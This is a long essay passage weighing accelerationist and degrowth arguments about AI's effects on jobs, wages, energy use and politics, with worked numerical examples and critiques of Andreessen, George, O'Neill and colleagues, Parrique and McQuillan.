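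Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both writing under pseudonyms, base the theory on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up energy, and that life is one such arrangement. Intelligence helps living things find more energy, and companies and markets do the same on a larger scale. In their view, markets adapt well because many competing experiments run at once, whereas regulators work from crude models and suppress variety. They conclude that people should speed up the process and follow the "will of the universe".

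The last step doesn't follow. Even if the universe tended towards ever greater energy use, that wouldn't make the tendency good, just as the tendency of cells to become cancerous isn't a reason to leave cancer untreated. One reader made much the same objection in a comment below the essay. Workers also have no reason to find the theory reassuring, because a market that rewards companies for capturing resources could favour companies without employees. Jezos and bayeslord don't discuss jobs or wages, and they have no particular allegiance to biological life.

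In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists what he calls "lies", the first of which is that technology takes jobs. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests heavily in AI. According to 404 Media, he had "e/acc" in his Twitter name and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders.

Andreessen reasons that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source of growth. In his view, markets steer technology towards what people want, and technology and markets together form a "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. He defines accelerationism as deliberately propelling technological development to keep this machine going. He wants energy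 use to rise a thousandfold and thinks the planet could support 50 billion people. The ideas he names as enemies include sustainability, tech ethics, the precautionary principle and degrowth.

Andreessen says that he is not a utopian and that his philosophy is not political. Meyer (2023) disagrees, with good reason, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto takes political positions by opposing regulation and a universal basic income, and its vision of income growth with "no upper bound" is extremely optimistic. Andreessen is less consistent about determinism. He describes an upward spiral that never ends, but closes by quoting the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open. His firm still promotes the text, and on January 1, 2026, it reposted a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it.

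### Why automation might not reduce employment

The economic argument does not depend on any of this philosophy. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen had already used it that June, and his colleague David George (2026), in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, gives a longer version. It has four premises:

1. The amount of work to be done is not fixed.
2. Automation lowers costs, and therefore prices.
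3. Lower prices raise demand, either for the same product or for others.
4. The new demand creates work that people will do.

If all four premises hold, automation does not cause lasting unemployment. Economists call the denial of the first premise the lump-of-labour fallacy, the assumption that every task a machine takes over leaves one fewer for humans.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of something, and software then doubles what each of them can make. Employment is the number of units sold divided by the number each worker makes. If demand grows to 250 units, the industry needs 125 workers (250 / 2). If demand grows only to 150 units, it needs 75. For employment to stay the same, demand has to grow as fast as productivity, which here means doubling to 200 units.

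A loss of 25 jobs in one industry need not mean 25 fewer jobs in the country. Suppose each worker costs $10, there are no other costs or profits, and customers have a fixed total to spend. Doubling productivity then cuts the price of a unit from $10 to $5:

| Case | Units sold | Workers | Spending on the product | Change in spending elsewhere | Change in jobs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
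| Before automation | 100 | 100 | $1,000 | – | – |
| Demand grows strongly | 250 | 125 | $1,250 | −$250 | −25 |
| Demand grows weakly | 150 | 75 | $750 | +$250 | +25 |

Total employment is the same in all three cases. When demand for the product grows weakly, customers have $250 left over, and spending it elsewhere pays for 25 jobs. When demand grows strongly, the industry attracts money and workers from other industries. An optimist about total employment therefore doesn't need to show that demand for every automated product will grow strongly. It matters more whether customers spend the money they save, and whether they spend it on things that people make.

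### Objections and replies

George writes that a job apocalypse would happen only if human wants suddenly stopped growing. Few economists who worry about AI dispute that wants are endless, but they can still doubt that satisfying them will take human labour. In the 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, for which demand collapsed even as demand for transport kept growing.

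The second premise can fail if companies keep the savings. In the example, halving the price raises demand to 250 units, which implies a price elasticity of about 1.3. If the company passes on only half its savings and charges $7.50, the same elasticity gives sales of about 146 units, and the company will need 73 workers instead of 125. Andreessen replies by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. That is strong evidence about past innovation as a whole, but it doesn't show how much a few large AI companies will keep, or how the rest will be divided between people who lose their jobs and everyone else.

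Demand for most things is limited. George concedes in a footnote that a third car is probably more than a household needs. Farming, his first historical example, shows the same limit. The share of American workers in farming fell from about a third in the early twentieth century to about 2% in 2017, although farm output almost tripled. Cheaper food did not save farm jobs, but jobs in factories, shops and hospitals made up for them, as in the last row of the table.

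That only works if customers spend the money. If customers in the example spend $100 of the spare $250 and save the rest, ten new jobs replace the 25 lost. George argues that even people who become fantastically rich from AI will have to spend their money somewhere, creating new service industries. Central banks can also cut interest rates to encourage borrowing and investment. These answers are reasonable if the change is gradual, but weaker if, as Goldman's economists expect, companies make most of their cuts in a recession, when spending is already falling.

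Even if total employment recovers, the transition may be long. George's evidence on travel agents is less reassuring than he suggests. The number of travel agents in the United States has roughly halved since 2000, while average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average. The share of Americans in work, adjusted for ageing, is about the same as in 2000, so he says that those who left found work elsewhere. But that share would also be the same if half of the former agents had retired early and younger people had filled new jobs. The higher average earnings don't prove that anyone got a raise, either. If one agent earns $600 a week and another $1,000, the average is $800, and it rises to $1,000 when the first one leaves.

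Andreessen claims that 300 years of history prove that technology drives wages up. Wages did rise enormously over that period, but not steadily. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that between 1780 and 1840, a period longer than a working life, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% while real wages rose by only 12%. George accepts that there will be "painful transitions" and says his firm supports retraining, but he does not estimate how long the transitions might last.

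The fourth premise is the most doubtful with AI. A tractor could not do the factory jobs that former farmhands took, but a sufficiently capable AI system might do both the old work and the new. Andreessen answers with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others. Suppose an AI system can write ten reports or answer twenty customers' messages in an hour, while Denise's son can write one report or answer ten messages. In the time it takes to answer one message, the system could write half a report, but he could write only a tenth of one. As long as AI time is scarce, the insurance company gets more done by leaving messages to him.

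Comparative advantage implies that the worker will have something to do, but it doesn't determine what the work will pay. If an AI can answer twenty messages an hour and the company can rent another hour of it for $1, the ten messages he can answer in an hour are worth 50 cents. Comparative advantage therefore protects his wage only while AI time remains expensive, and George himself writes that the price of cognition is collapsing. George could still be right about total employment if people moved into care, building or other work that software can't do, though he also expects AI to make robots much more useful.

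Andreessen argues that technology raises wages because employers pay for what a worker adds to output. But technology can raise output per worker without raising what one more worker would add. A call centre where two people supervise a thousand chatbots has very high output per worker, yet a third person might add almost nothing.

George also accuses pessimists of a failure of imagination, since few people in 2000 could have pictured an industry that helps companies move to cloud computing. He is right that new kinds of job may appear even if nobody can name them yet, but the fact that most of today's were unforeseen does not show that people rather than machines will do the next ones. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, treat this as an open question. They expect AI to change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs, but they also consider scenarios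 up to the complete obsolescence of human labour.

When interviewers press Andreessen on full automation, he also predicts that prices would collapse, so that things that now cost $100 would sell for a penny (Fortune, 2025). A person with $5,000 in savings would be rich at such prices, except that housing could stay expensive in places like central London, where AI can't make more land. Someone with no savings and no wage couldn't pay even the penny, and Andreessen opposes a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". With this reply he also drops his claim about jobs and makes one about living standards instead. Yet he says people are meant to be useful, productive and proud, and cheap goods would not provide that.

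Finally, optimists point to the record so far. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's co-founder, argues that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 without the predicted destruction of jobs, according to Fortune (2026). This record counts against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of systems that can do far more than those of 2012, or even 2024. George fairly summarizes recent research as finding no overall effect on employment, except in entry-level jobs in exposed occupations. He adds that companies on earnings calls describe AI as an aid to workers about eight times as often as a substitute. Executives have good reasons to describe it that way, so this is weak evidence of what they will do.

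The lump-of-labour argument is a good answer to the claim that automation must cause lasting unemployment. It can't show that AI will never cause it, because the fourth premise is about which tasks machines will be unable to do, or will be too expensive to use for, and economic history can't settle that.

### The radiologists

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, often illustrates the optimists' case with radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. But in 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places, and radiologists earned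 about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

Huang explains this by separating a job's tasks from its purpose. He argues that reading scans is a task and diagnosing disease is the purpose, so a hospital that reads scans faster can see more patients and needs more radiologists. One study that Mousa cites found that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved interpretation time, each case would take 18% less time overall, and demand for scans would have to grow by about 22% (1 / 0.82) to keep every radiologist busy. Even if AI did all the interpretation, growth of 56% (1 / 0.64) would be enough. In an ageing country where doctors order more scans every year, demand could grow by either amount.

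The example is a success for the optimists, and a fairer test than most, because Hinton picked the occupation before anyone knew the outcome. It shows that a forecast about a job can fail badly even when the forecaster is largely right about a task. It does not show that AI increased the number of radiologists. Older patients need more scans whether or not software helps read them, and the limited supply of training places pushes up pay. In most cases a doctor still has to sign the report, partly because of liability and insurance rules. Much of radiologists' protection has therefore come from regulation, which accelerationists usually want to remove.

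Most occupations lack such protection. Nobody needs a licence to answer an insurance company's messages, and customers have no obvious reason to send more messages if answering them costs the company less. George himself notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of customer service representatives to fall.

### How accelerationists argue

Techno-optimists often combine the economic argument with rhetoric that presents technological progress as inevitable. Jezos and bayeslord derive this inevitability from physics, and Andreessen describes progress as a spiral that has run for hundreds of years. If nobody could stop progress, its opponents would be harmless and there would be nothing to accelerate. Yet all three writers urge people to act, which assumes that people's choices matter. Talk of what AI will do to jobs also obscures who is responsible. Rehak (2025), in *AI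 Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that describing AI systems as agents diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and deploy them. Denise's son would lose his job because managers chose to replace him when they could have kept him.

Accelerationists also argue that delaying AI does harm. Andreessen writes that AI could prevent many deaths, and that deaths caused by slowing it down are "a form of murder". The point is serious, because people die when a treatment arrives five years late. But he leaves out any deaths caused by haste, which a fair count would include. The argument also applies far more to medicine than to jobs, since a government could tax the replacement of call-centre workers without delaying new drugs.

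Appeals to past technologies are the most persuasive part of the rhetoric, because the history is largely true. George discusses tractors, electric motors and spreadsheets under the heading "Luddite Fails". He reports that the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. These figures support his view that technology changes the mix of jobs, but they don't show how many bookkeepers became analysts, which may matter more to bookkeepers.

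Labels such as "doomer" and "decel" make opponents of accelerationism look like one group. Studio Dirt defines "AI doomers" as people who think AI will bring humanity to a tragic end, and "decels" as people who want to slow technology down or favour degrowth. George uses "doomer" more than ten times for people who expect mass unemployment, a far milder prediction than extinction. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, describes e/acc as a counterforce to the "degrowth and doomer movements". A union that wants six months' notice of layoffs, an environmentalist who wants less consumption and a researcher who fears extinction have little in common, and an argument that answers one of them does not answer the others. The labels also describe the public poorly, since most of the 71% of Americans who expect fewer jobs probably belong to no movement.

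### Fourteen texts by AI leaders

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analyses texts by powerful people in AI to find out how common such rhetoric is. The "doctrine" is excessive trust in technology as the answer to complex social problems. The study identified 19 people who run or finance leading AI companies and analysed two texts, published between 2017 and 2025, by each of the seven who had written most on the subject. The seven include Andreessen, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

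Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences with codes. Some codes mark signs of the doctrine, such as treating technology as the engine of progress or promising a near-utopian future. Others mark responses to concerns, such as dismissing them or proposing a technical fix. A further set counts against the doctrine, including admitting a risk or proposing a remedy that isn't mainly technological. Each code has a weight of 1 or 2, and the scores are per thousand words. If P is the total for the doctrine and A the total against it, then

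adherence = P − A

balance = the smaller of P and A, divided by (P + A)

A 2,000-word text with six sentences on technology as the engine of progress (weight 2) and four that overvalue efficiency (weight 1) gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1, or 8 points. If its responses to concerns add 2 points, P is 10. If A is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 5/15, or 0.33, so the text favours the doctrine but includes some of the opposing case. Balance is 0 for a completely one-sided text and 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

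The leaders differed a good deal. Andreessen's two texts were extreme examples of one-sided support, while Amodei's remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. Ten of the 14 texts combined a utopian future with technology as the engine of progress. Thirteen admitted risks, but each then managed, justified or resolved the concern in a way that favoured technology. Andreessen's manifesto admitted no concerns. Pérez-Urbina also identified a "benign techno-optimism", which combines great hopes with an insistence that society has to steer the technology, in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and an essay by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI.

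The finding about risks is the most useful one for the debate about jobs, because readers may take a leader's admission that some jobs will disappear as a sign of balance when it serves to introduce the next promise. George's essay similarly moves from painful transitions to "abundant intelligence" within a few paragraphs. Under Pérez-Urbina's coding, though, George's support for retraining would count against the doctrine, because retraining is not a technological remedy.

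There is less evidence for Pérez-Urbina's claim that enthusiasm surged after ChatGPT appeared. Pérez-Urbina notes that four of the five texts most dismissive of concerns came after ChatGPT. But so did ten of the 14 texts in the sample, so three or four of any five would be expected by chance. Adherence rose between the first and second text for five of the seven authors, but if each had been equally likely to move in either direction, five or more would have risen 23% of the time. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that the occasion for a text also matters. Amodei, for example, wrote one of his for a government summit on AI safety and the other to describe AI's benefits.

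The scores also depend on one researcher's judgement and choice of weights, and they don't measure whether a statement is true. Refuting a mistaken fear raises a text's score for the doctrine whether the refutation is sound or poor. The study leaves out podcasts, interviews and short posts, which excludes Huang and Elon Musk, and it doesn't test how readers respond.

### The case put to voters in 2026

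In the 2026 US elections, the AI industry took its case to voters through Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Lonsdale also supported the group, which wanted one national set of rules for AI instead of separate state laws. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, presented regulation rather than AI as the threat to workers, accusing their opponents of trying to slow AI down and of keeping American workers from sharing in innovation and new jobs.

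Its first prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored a law that has little to do with employment and requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. One of the group's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration agents use, although Lonsdale co-founded the company. Other advertisements supported candidates on familiar party themes without mentioning AI.

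This is a common tactic for industry groups, and it made sense given public opinion. Few Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and most of those with a view expect it to eliminate jobs. In the experiment with mock news articles, the negative article moved opinion about twice as far as the positive one. An advertisement promising that AI will create jobs would have raised a subject on which most voters disagreed with the advertiser. But one AI company, Anthropic, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who favour regulating AI.

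## Techno-pessimism, Luddism and the degrowth case against AI

The critics whom accelerationists call "doomers" and "decels" disagree about what is wrong with AI, and even about whether it works. Some would welcome it if workers had a say in how employers use it, while others would object to its electricity use no matter who controlled it.

### Four positions that opponents lump together

Techno-pessimists expect AI to do more harm than good under present conditions, but they can reach that conclusion for different reasons. One may still think that the same software would be beneficial in a country with stronger unions or better laws.

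Luddism is opposition to machines based on who controls them and who loses from them. The name comes from English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. *We should all be Luddites* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, describes them as skilled craftsmen who feared that a few owners, backed by the state, would use machines to take control of their livelihoods. It draws on the journalist Brian Merchant, whose book *Blood in the Machine* presents the Luddites as fighting the "enclosure" of their future rather than technology.

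Degrowth is a programme for the whole economy. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) quotes the economist Timothée Parrique, who defines it as a democratically planned reduction of production and consumption that lightens the ecological footprint and attends to justice and wellbeing. Post-growth is a broader term that covers everyone who thinks rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth, including those who would be content with level output.

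People who fear that AI will cause human extinction worry about systems so capable that humans lose control of them. They can still be enthusiastic about economic growth and every other technology.

| Position | What its holders object to | What would satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Techno-pessimism | More harm than good under present conditions | Better conditions, or evidence of less harm |
| Luddism | Owners' control over machines and workers' losses | A say for workers and a share of the gains |
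| Degrowth | Production beyond ecological limits | Lower resource use in rich countries |
| Fear of extinction | Loss of control over very capable AI | Proof that people can control it, even if it does every job |

Many writers combine these positions, but one doesn't imply another. The Brookings commentary calls for limits on monitoring workers and on replacing human decision-makers, but not for a smaller economy. Gilbert's *Dark Degrowth* calls for a Luddite revival as part of degrowth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) combine post-growth economics with the fear that AI could cause human extinction. They cite a survey in which 38% of computer scientists saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, though about two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. They are not opposed to AI as such,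 and suggest that a very advanced system might make it feasible to plan an economy without relying on markets.

### The argument from growth

O'Neill and colleagues give the fullest version of the degrowth-leaning case. They argue that companies build AI to raise output and profit, but that more output adds little to people's wellbeing in rich countries, while data centres and the production they make possible put pressure on ecological limits. They also argue that the gains from automation go mainly to owners. They conclude that governments should restrain AI and share out work and income.

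To support their claim about profit, O'Neill and colleagues point to the race between companies such as Google and OpenAI for revenue, data and market dominance. Andreessen would agree that companies seek profit but reply that they earn it by giving people what they want. O'Neill and colleagues answer that markets respond to people's ability to pay, and that advertising shapes what people want. A simpler answer in the case of jobs is that when an insurance company buys a chatbot, the choice is made by its managers, not by the clerks and customers who have to live with the result.

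O'Neill and colleagues go too far, though, when they write that building human-level AI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. A company can want profit and train its model to do something else, such as answer questions politely. O'Neill and colleagues would rather give AI the goal of meeting everyone's needs within ecological limits, which they think is less likely to end in disaster than maximising GDP. But developers would still have to get the AI to interpret that goal as intended. A system that took "use fewer resources" too literally could also be dangerous to people, because they use a lot of resources.

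### Whether growth still improves lives

The claim about wellbeing set off a public dispute in 2026. On June 26, John Burn-Murdoch, the Financial Times' chief data reporter, argued in *The shrinking arguments for degrowth* (2026) that life satisfaction had continued to rise with income per head even in countries as rich as the United States. He also argued that growth now often reduces environmental damage, raises the incomes of the poorest and benefits ordinary workers. Ten days later, Parrique's *A response to the Financial Times* (2026) went through the studies the column linked to.

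Americans have reported about the same life satisfaction for decades, although they have become much richer. In the main study on wellbeing, the economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik suggest that people may have raised their standards, so that a score of 7 out of 10 in 2008 described a better life than the same score fifty years earlier. Their data cover only the United States and end in 2008. They conclude that the truth probably lies between no improvement and a doubling of happiness, so Parrique is right that the column overstated their result. But if so, growth did make Americans somewhat happier, which doesn't help the case for degrowth.

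Parrique also overstates one of his sources. He says a paper by the economist Lant Pritchett shows that growth "entirely" loses its correlation with wellbeing above a certain income, but the passage he quotes says only that the correlation becomes much weaker.

Both men could be partly right if wellbeing depends on the percentage by which income rises. An extra $1,000 would then do about five times as much good for someone on $15,000, a 6.7% rise, as for someone on $75,000, a 1.3% rise. Growth would always help, but the same money would help poorer people far more, which is a better argument for redistribution than for producing less.

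Average income is also a poor guide to the value of AI because it matters what the extra output consists of. A person could reasonably want more AI in medicine and less in customer service, for example. A review that O'Neill and colleagues cite found that studies of AI's effect on wellbeing were about evenly split. The studies reported the most positive effects on income, cognitive abilities and health, and the most negative on inequality, social relationships and employment.

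### Data centres and ecological limits

In 2010 the largest data centre could draw 0.1 gigawatts of power. Some now draw up to 2 gigawatts, enough for 1.6 million homes, according to *Beyond a moratorium* (Resilience, 2026) by Kirsten Stade of CASSE, which campaigns for a steady-state economy. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* reports that the Stratos Project, a complex planned for rural Utah, would use about 9 gigawatts, twice as much electricity as the whole state uses now.

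These numbers matter a great deal to Utah's grid, but the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. The ecological case therefore depends more on future construction and on how AI affects the rest of the economy. O'Neill and colleagues worry most about the effect on the economy. They note that over 80% of studies find AI good for the environment, but most of these studies examine a single application, such as managing a power grid, and ignore any increase in total production.

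Degrowth advocates expect the rebound effect to cancel out efficiency gains, because cheaper production leads people to consume more. George relies on the same rise in demand to protect jobs. If software halves the electricity needed for each unit and sales rise from 100 units to 250, electricity use rises by a quarter. If sales rise only to 150, it falls by a quarter. A large rise in demand is therefore good for employment but bad for the environment. Someone who predicts both mass job loss and soaring energy use has to assume that AI cuts the labour needed for each unit by a larger proportion than the energy. If each unit needed a fifth of the labour and half the electricity, sales of 250 units would halve the workforce and still raise electricity use by a quarter.

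The usual objection is that economies can grow while doing less environmental damage, which economists call decoupling. Human Progress, a pro-growth website, argues that degrowth falsely assumes growth requires more physical resources. The preprint Burn-Murdoch linked to is more cautious. It found that five of nine indicators had fallen in high-income countries, including carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide emissions, but no clear fall in material footprint, the raw materials that a country's consumption requires. Parrique adds that some of the improvements are smaller than they seem, because rich countries reduced their farmland partly by importing more food.

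His best point is that emissions are falling too slowly. High-income countries' carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 0.8% a year over the past decade, but according to the preprint, limiting warming to 1.5°C requires global cuts ten times as fast. Over 25 years, cuts of 0.8% a year would lower emissions by 18%, while cuts of 8% a year would lower them by 88%.

But shrinking the economy would not close that gap by itself. If output in these countries grew by 1.5% a year, emissions per unit of output must have fallen by about 2.3% a year, and total emissions would have fallen at that rate with no growth. Reaching 8% without a faster fall in emissions per unit would require output to shrink by almost 6% a year, or 45% in a decade. Degrowth therefore needs rapid technical progress nearly as much as green growth does.

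The ecological argument is also a better case for limiting energy use than for limiting AI. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resource use, which could apply to data centres, and taxes that make polluters pay for the damage they cause. A strict cap on a country's emissions would work the same way whether people used the electricity for chatbots or air conditioning. SCNAT's *Artificial intelligence can boost economic growth in an unprecedented way* warns that today's investment commits countries to infrastructure they will find hard to abandon. If so, the case for singling out data centres is stronger.

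### Who gets the gains

Burn-Murdoch wrote that workers' pay and output had moved in "virtual lockstep". He linked to a report by Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, who found that American productivity grew by a factor of 4.1 between 1948 and 2022 and average hourly compensation by a factor of 3.9. Parrique replies that averages hide inequality. From 1973 to 2022 productivity rose by 111%, but the median worker's compensation rose by only 50%. If the median worker earned the equivalent of $20 an hour in 1973, that worker would have earned $30 in 2022, compared with $42 if pay had kept up with productivity.

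Parrique is right about the typical worker, but these figures don't show that owners took the difference. Average compensation nearly kept up with productivity, so most of the difference seems to have gone to better-paid employees. That weakens the claim that automation has mainly enriched shareholders so far. AI could change this by replacing highly paid employees too. O'Neill and colleagues quote Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and blames the capitalist system rather than the technology.

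Parrique's reply is weaker on the poorest. The research Burn-Murdoch cited found that the incomes of the poorest fifth rise roughly in line with the average. Parrique says this shows only that growth leaves their share unchanged. But a constant share of a larger economy is more money, which lowers poverty by any fixed standard. He has better evidence on employment, citing a UN report that puts the correlation between growth and falling unemployment in rich countries since 2012 at only 0.34. This means growth accounts for about 12% (0.34²) of the variation, so workers can't count on growth alone to bring jobs.

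### Sharing the work

If AI raises output per hour, people can use the gain to produce more, to employ fewer workers or to work less. For unchanged output,

new hours = old hours / (1 + increase in hourly output)

With a 25% increase, 40 hours become 40 / 1.25, or 32. Take a company whose 100 workers each make one unit an hour and earn $25 an hour, and suppose AI raises their hourly output by 25%:

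| Use of the gain | Workers | Hours a week | Units a week | Weekly wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | $100,000 |
| More output | 100 | 40 | 5,000 | $100,000 |
| Fewer workers | 80 | 40 | 4,000 | $80,000 |
| Shorter week, same weekly pay | 100 | 32 | 4,000 | $100,000 |
| Shorter week, 10% less output | 100 | 28.8 | 3,600 | $90,000 |

The 32-hour week saves 20 jobs and gives everyone an extra day off, but the company gains nothing financially from buying the software. A rival that dismisses 20 workers pays a fifth less in wages and can undercut the company's prices. Work-sharing on this scale therefore needs a law or an agreement covering the whole industry, and even then foreign companies might not follow. It also costs more to train and insure 100 people than 80.

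Only the last row is degrowth in the strict sense, and in that row weekly pay falls from $1,000 to $900 unless profits or taxes cover the difference. Watt the Econ's *Growth, Degrowth, and Relative Decline* criticizes a study that reported public support for degrowth, because the study described attractive policies without mentioning any fall in output or income. The objection is fair, since people can like a four-day week at full pay without accepting a smaller economy.

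Productivity will also rise much faster in some jobs than in others. A chatbot can't help Denise clean teeth 25% faster, so a 32-hour week would leave her dental practice with a fifth fewer appointments unless it hired more hygienists. If AI let each clerk at her son's insurance company handle ten times as many messages, sharing the remaining work equally would give them a four-hour week, and few employers would run an office that way. Work-sharing suits moderate gains spread over many jobs, and it becomes less practical as AI comes closer to doing a whole job.

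In that case, O'Neill and colleagues prefer a job guarantee, in which the government pays people for useful work such as mental health support or restoring damaged land. They fear that a basic income, the policy degrowth writers propose most often, would leave a "meaning vacuum". Jacobs's survey gives some support to each side, since most workers would accept less than their current pay to quit, but some would refuse to quit even for more.

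O'Neill and colleagues also think society should use AI for work that people dislike. They compared Frey and Osborne's automation ratings for 417 occupations with newer ones from Eloundou's team. The most automatable jobs in the older data tended to be less satisfying and meaningful, but this pattern weakens or even reverses in the newer data, where teachers and therapists are among the exposed workers. Their proposal would be hard to apply to jobs, because many people who dislike data entry depend on the wages.

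### Decomputing

Dan McQuillan, who studies the social effects of computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, proposes a more radical programme called decomputing. In June 2024 he described it as "a logic for resisting datacentres", according to HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024). He later defined it in *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* as combining degrowth with critical technopolitics, by which he means treating technology as a product of political choices and a means of imposing them. His preprint *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026) adds "deautomatisation" and presents decomputing as a way to reduce harm and build infrastructure for the common good.

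McQuillan objects mainly to AI's scale. AI needs vast amounts of data, hardware and electricity, and he thinks it most easily replaces institutions that are already centralised and treat people as abstract cases. He therefore wants local groups to resist large data centres and decide for themselves in assemblies instead of appealing to the authorities. In workplaces and schools, union branches or parents' associations would form people's councils that can refuse AI.

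The councils would judge a technology by its conviviality, an idea from the social critic Ivan Illich. A convivial tool increases its user's independence and stays under the user's control. McQuillan recommends questions from a checklist by Andrea Vetter, such as how a technology affects relations between people and how it interacts with living things. He gives the occupied GKN factory as a positive example, where workers are switching from making lorry axles to making cargo bikes and solar panels.

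O'Neill and colleagues also start from Illich but reach a different answer. They accept AI as a specialised tool, such as the program AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but reject autonomous systems that make decisions for people. McQuillan says the technologies that the far right uses to advance its vision are innately anti-worker. So the result depends heavily on the judgement of whoever applies the criterion. A council of translators might ban a translation program that a council of refugees would find liberating, and McQuillan doesn't say whose decision should prevail.

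Girard and colleagues describe another difficulty, the ratchet effect. Once a society has organised itself around a technology, individuals can't easily go back. If an insurance company closes its telephone line, a customer who gives up their smartphone can no longer make a claim. They suggest starting with small simplifications from below, and mention a student project that ran a web server on a salvaged, solar-powered phone. The difference in scale between that server and a 2-gigawatt data centre gives some idea of how much people would have to do without.

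### Campaigns against data centres and Sanders's proposals

Degrowth as a programme has little support in national politics, but opposition to data centres has given some of its themes a much larger audience. Rebbani's *Draining water and straining grids* describes local campaigns in India, Australia, Chile, Europe and the United States over water, electricity bills, pollution and land. Godfrey's *Stop Dirty Data Centres* (2026) reports that European groups held joint days of action on November 6 and 7, 2026, to demand a moratorium on data centre expansion. On December 5, an international group of organisers used Common Dreams' *Down With Data Centers* (2026) to announce another day of action, citing climate emissions, mass surveillance and military uses of AI.

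Campaigns against data centres can recruit people who have no opinion about GDP, such as a farmer who wants to keep a well from running dry, but this breadth also limits what the campaigns can demand. Tsui and Martin (2026) point out in *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* that opposition based only on what people experience nearby would lose its basis if companies put data centres in space. The same would be true on earth if a company used clean power, recycled its water and paid the neighbours well. None of these changes would address objections about job loss.

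In March 2026, the independent US senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 (Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026), with nine Democratic co-sponsors (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill covers facilities above 20 megawatts, a threshold one-fifth the size of the largest data centre in 2010. *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Oladimeji, 2026) lists conditions for resuming construction, including measures to prevent job losses, a fair division of AI's economic benefits, no increase in consumers' utility costs and approval by local communities.

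The moratorium would have no fixed end date. It would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ends it, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Companies can now build data centers while Congress is deadlocked, but the bill would prevent that, giving the industry a strong reason to accept some regulation. This incentive may be the bill's main value as a bargaining position, since the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a story carried by WRTV as *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

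Neither sponsor presents this as degrowth. The bill's text refers to the "safety and prosperity of the American people", and Senator Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that the aim is to give democracy time to catch up with AI. Stade welcomes the bill but wants to go further with a "Limits to AI Act", which she presents as a response to AI's threats to humanity and nature. Sanders's other proposals are closer to ordinary labour politics. In 2024 he introduced a bill to shorten the standard working week to 32 hours over four years without loss of pay, and he has since called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

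A moratorium on new data centres is an indirect way to save jobs. Existing data centres would keep running, and O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the size of model needed for a given difficult task halves every three months. At that rate, a model one sixteenth the size could do the same task a year later, so the insurance company could still afford its chatbot. The moratorium would first affect construction workers, who have gained jobs from the building boom. A shorter working week or a tax on replacing workers would address job loss more directly, though each has its own difficulties.

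### How the critics argue

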